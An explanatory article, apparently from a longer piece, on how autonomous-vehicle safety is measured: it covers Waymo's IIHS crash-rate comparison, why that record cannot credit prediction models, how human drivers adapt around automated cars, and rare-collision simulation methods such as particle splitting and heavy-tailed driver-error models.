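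Differences between cities explain little of the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, so the overall human rate isn't quite the right comparison. But weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there only changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate, based on two crashes, was slightly higher than the human rate.

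Within each city, the comparison is rougher. The San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has mileage by speed limit to adjust for this. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers', but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be hurt.

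No Waymo car in the study had a fatal crash. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in the same places, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have a 33% chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, the record shows only that Waymo's fatal crash rate was below about 2.7 times the human rate. It would take roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that Waymo's rate was lower than the human one.

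The study covers only Waymo, because no other company publishes enough mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), this means nobody can work out how often the other companies' cars crash.

### Why the prediction model can't take the credit

A crash rate measures the whole vehicle and how its owner runs it. Waymo's result reflects the sensors, the planner, the car's speed choices, the roads it avoids and the remote staff who can assist it. The software is also never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, as some of the human drivers in the comparison are. Good forecasts of other drivers probably help, but a car with mediocre forecasts and cautious planning could have a similar record.

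A low crash rate doesn't show that the forecasts are calibrated either. If a prediction module made every collision probability ten times too high, the planner would keep longer gaps and brake for harmless vehicles, and the car might crash less often. Passengers would notice the braking, but the crash record wouldn't show that the probabilities were too high.

To attribute a reduction in crashes to the prediction module, a company would have to run two versions of the car that differed only in that module. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, reliably detecting a 10% reduction would take about 1.2 billion miles with each version, and a 20% reduction nearly 280 million. Comparing hard braking and near-crashes instead would be faster, but it would require assuming that they change in step with crashes.

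A company with complete logs could run a simpler calibration check. For every encounter, the software would record the probability of a crash given the path the car was about to take, including any braking. Over the 50 million miles in the IIHS study, these probabilities should add up to about 64, though chance alone could put the crash count between 48 and 80. A total of 6,400 would show that the software greatly overstates the danger. The check covers only the average, so a model could pass while underestimating the risk in dangerous encounters and overestimating it in harmless ones. Federal crash reports can't be used even for this check, because they describe crashes but not the forecasts made before them.

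### How people drive around automated cars

Most of the models described so far were trained on data from people driving among other people. If drivers behave differently near an automated car, those models' predictions will be wrong for the encounters in which an automated car would use them.

A Dutch field test, *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, looked for such differences. Eighteen people drove on a closed site and met both an ordinary car and one that appeared to drive itself, although a person was secretly in control. The researchers measured how closely the participants followed, how they overtook and their critical gap, the smallest gap they would accept when pulling out. The critical gap was significantly smaller in front of the supposedly automated car. The researchers also gave participants favourable or unfavourable information about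 automated cars, to see whether it changed their trust and their driving.

Even a small shift in drivers' critical gaps could affect a forecast. Suppose these gaps average 5 seconds in ordinary traffic, with a standard deviation of 1 second. About 16% of drivers would then pull out into a 4-second gap. If the average fell to 4.5 seconds in front of an automated car, about 31% would. A model trained on ordinary traffic would predict about half as many cars pulling out as actually did. These values are invented, and a test of 18 drivers on a closed site can't provide reliable ones.

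Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, sorted 36 drivers into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups and showed them encounters with automated and human-driven cars in a supervised web experiment. The aggressive and moderate groups felt more anxious and less comfortable with the automated cars and were more likely to behave aggressively towards them. These results come from questionnaires, and people may act differently at the wheel.

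Drivers might be reacting to the fact that the car is automated or only to how it moves. An automated car tends to hold a steadier speed, and anyone can safely follow a steady car more closely. The driving-simulator study *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* separates the two explanations by having participants follow four kinds of lead vehicle, one for each combination of automated or ordinary appearance and automated or human driving style. A prediction model that receives the lead car's movements could learn how drivers respond to its driving style from ordinary traffic, but it could learn how they respond to its appearance only from recordings that include automated cars.

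The IIHS figures give a rough check on how harmful the adaptation is. If people followed Waymo's cars much more closely and nothing else changed, they should hit those cars from behind more often than they hit one another. They hit them from behind 13 times, compared with the 22 expected. People may still follow Waymo's cars more closely, because gentler braking by those cars could more than offset the added risk.

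### Simulating collisions too rare to wait for

Researchers turn to simulation when real crashes are too few, but rare events are a problem there too. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* simulates two automated cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, both moving into the empty middle lane at the same time. One car notices the other only when it comes close, then calculates the time to collision and returns to its lane if that is 10 seconds or less.

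The method, called particle splitting, breaks the rare event into several more likely ones. The researchers drew six nested ellipses around each car, the largest twice the size of the smallest, and counted a collision when the smallest ones touched. The collision probability is then a product:

$$P(\text{collision}) = \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \cdots \times \gamma_6$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the chance that the ellipses at level $k$ touch, given that those at the level before did. The program starts 100 runs and keeps those in which the largest ellipses touch. It copies these until there are 100 again, continues each copy with fresh random disturbances, and repeats this at every level. If one run in ten got through each level, the collision probability would be one in a million. Plain simulation would need about a million runs to see a single collision, while splitting would use 600 partial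 ones.

The next table gives the results per million lane changes. The first column, calculated from the paper's settings, is the sideways distance between the cars' centres at which one car detects the other when the two are level.

| Noticing distance | Particle splitting | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.60 m | 191 | 180 |
| 3.71 m | 86 | 79 |
| 3.81 m | 7.6 | 0 |
| 3.87 m | 2.9 | 0 |
| 3.96 m | 0.54 | 0 |

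The two methods agree well in the top two rows, but the third row is puzzling. A figure of 79 per million suggests that the plain simulation used at least a million runs. By the rule of three, no collisions in a million runs would put the rate below about 3 per million, but splitting gives 7.6. Either the plain simulation used fewer runs in that row or the splitting estimate is too high. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), a benchmark report on stochastic models, includes the same lane-change case and repeats the conclusion that splitting is better because plain simulation found no collisions.

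The simulated collision probability also depends heavily on the settings. Noticing the other car 35 centimetres sooner makes a collision about 350 times less likely. The ellipses that represent the cars are wider than the cars themselves, so the simulation counts a collision when two cars side by side still have about two-thirds of a metre between them.

The simulated drivers are even simpler. Human-driven cars follow the two automated ones in the scenario, but the simulation has no equations of motion for them, so they can't brake, hesitate or get in the way. Both automated cars travel at a constant 20 metres per second and can only steer, and one never reacts to the other. The method can calculate a very small probability accurately, but that probability applies only to this simulation.

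### Giving simulated drivers realistic mistakes

Simulated drivers usually vary because the program adds random noise to their behaviour, and the shape of that noise largely determines how often they crash. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to forecast a car's acceleration and the standard deviation around the forecast. They then counted how often the real acceleration was more than five standard deviations away, in recordings of both human-driven and automated cars. A bell curve puts that chance at about 6 in 10 million. The recorded frequency was on average 71,000 times higher than the bell curve predicted. They propose a curve with a much heavier tail:

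$$P(\text{deviation} > s) = \left(1 + \frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here $s$ is the size of the deviation in standard deviations, and the constants $a > 0$ and $k < 0$ are fitted to the recordings. For the Waymo recordings, the fitted curve gives about a 3% chance of exceeding five standard deviations. Across all the datasets, the observed frequency averaged 0.88 times the curve's prediction.

The comparison makes the bell curve look somewhat worse than it is. If the 71,000 refers to a standard bell curve, an average of about 4% of deviations exceeded five of the network's standard deviations. Had those standard deviations been correct, the share could have been at most 4%, and only if every other forecast had been perfect. They were therefore probably much too small, and a wider bell curve would have closed part of the gap. The researchers report that simulations with their curve produce crash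 rates in line with real statistics for both human-driven and automated cars. An earlier simulator had reached plausible rates only after its developers scaled down its collision predictions by several orders of magnitude.

Other simulators give drivers lapses of attention instead. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), each simulated driver has some chance at every moment of ignoring nearby vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while. This is closer to how people really crash, and it matters for interaction-aware models because a driver who hasn't seen the ego vehicle won't give way to it. To get enough collisions, the researchers multiply the base probability of each predicted collision type by 3,000. In this kind of sampling, each collision then counts for proportionally less in the final rate. For realism, *Human Behavior-Informed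 Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves recorded crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), a successor to the inattention simulator, adjusts the chance of each kind of human error until the simulated mix of crash types matches real records. The adjustment assumes that crashes rise in proportion to the errors that cause them, but if a crash needs two inattentive drivers, doubling the chance of inattention would quadruple the crashes. Because the paper fits the simulator to the crash records, its agreement with those records isn't independent evidence that it gives the right probability for any particular encounter.
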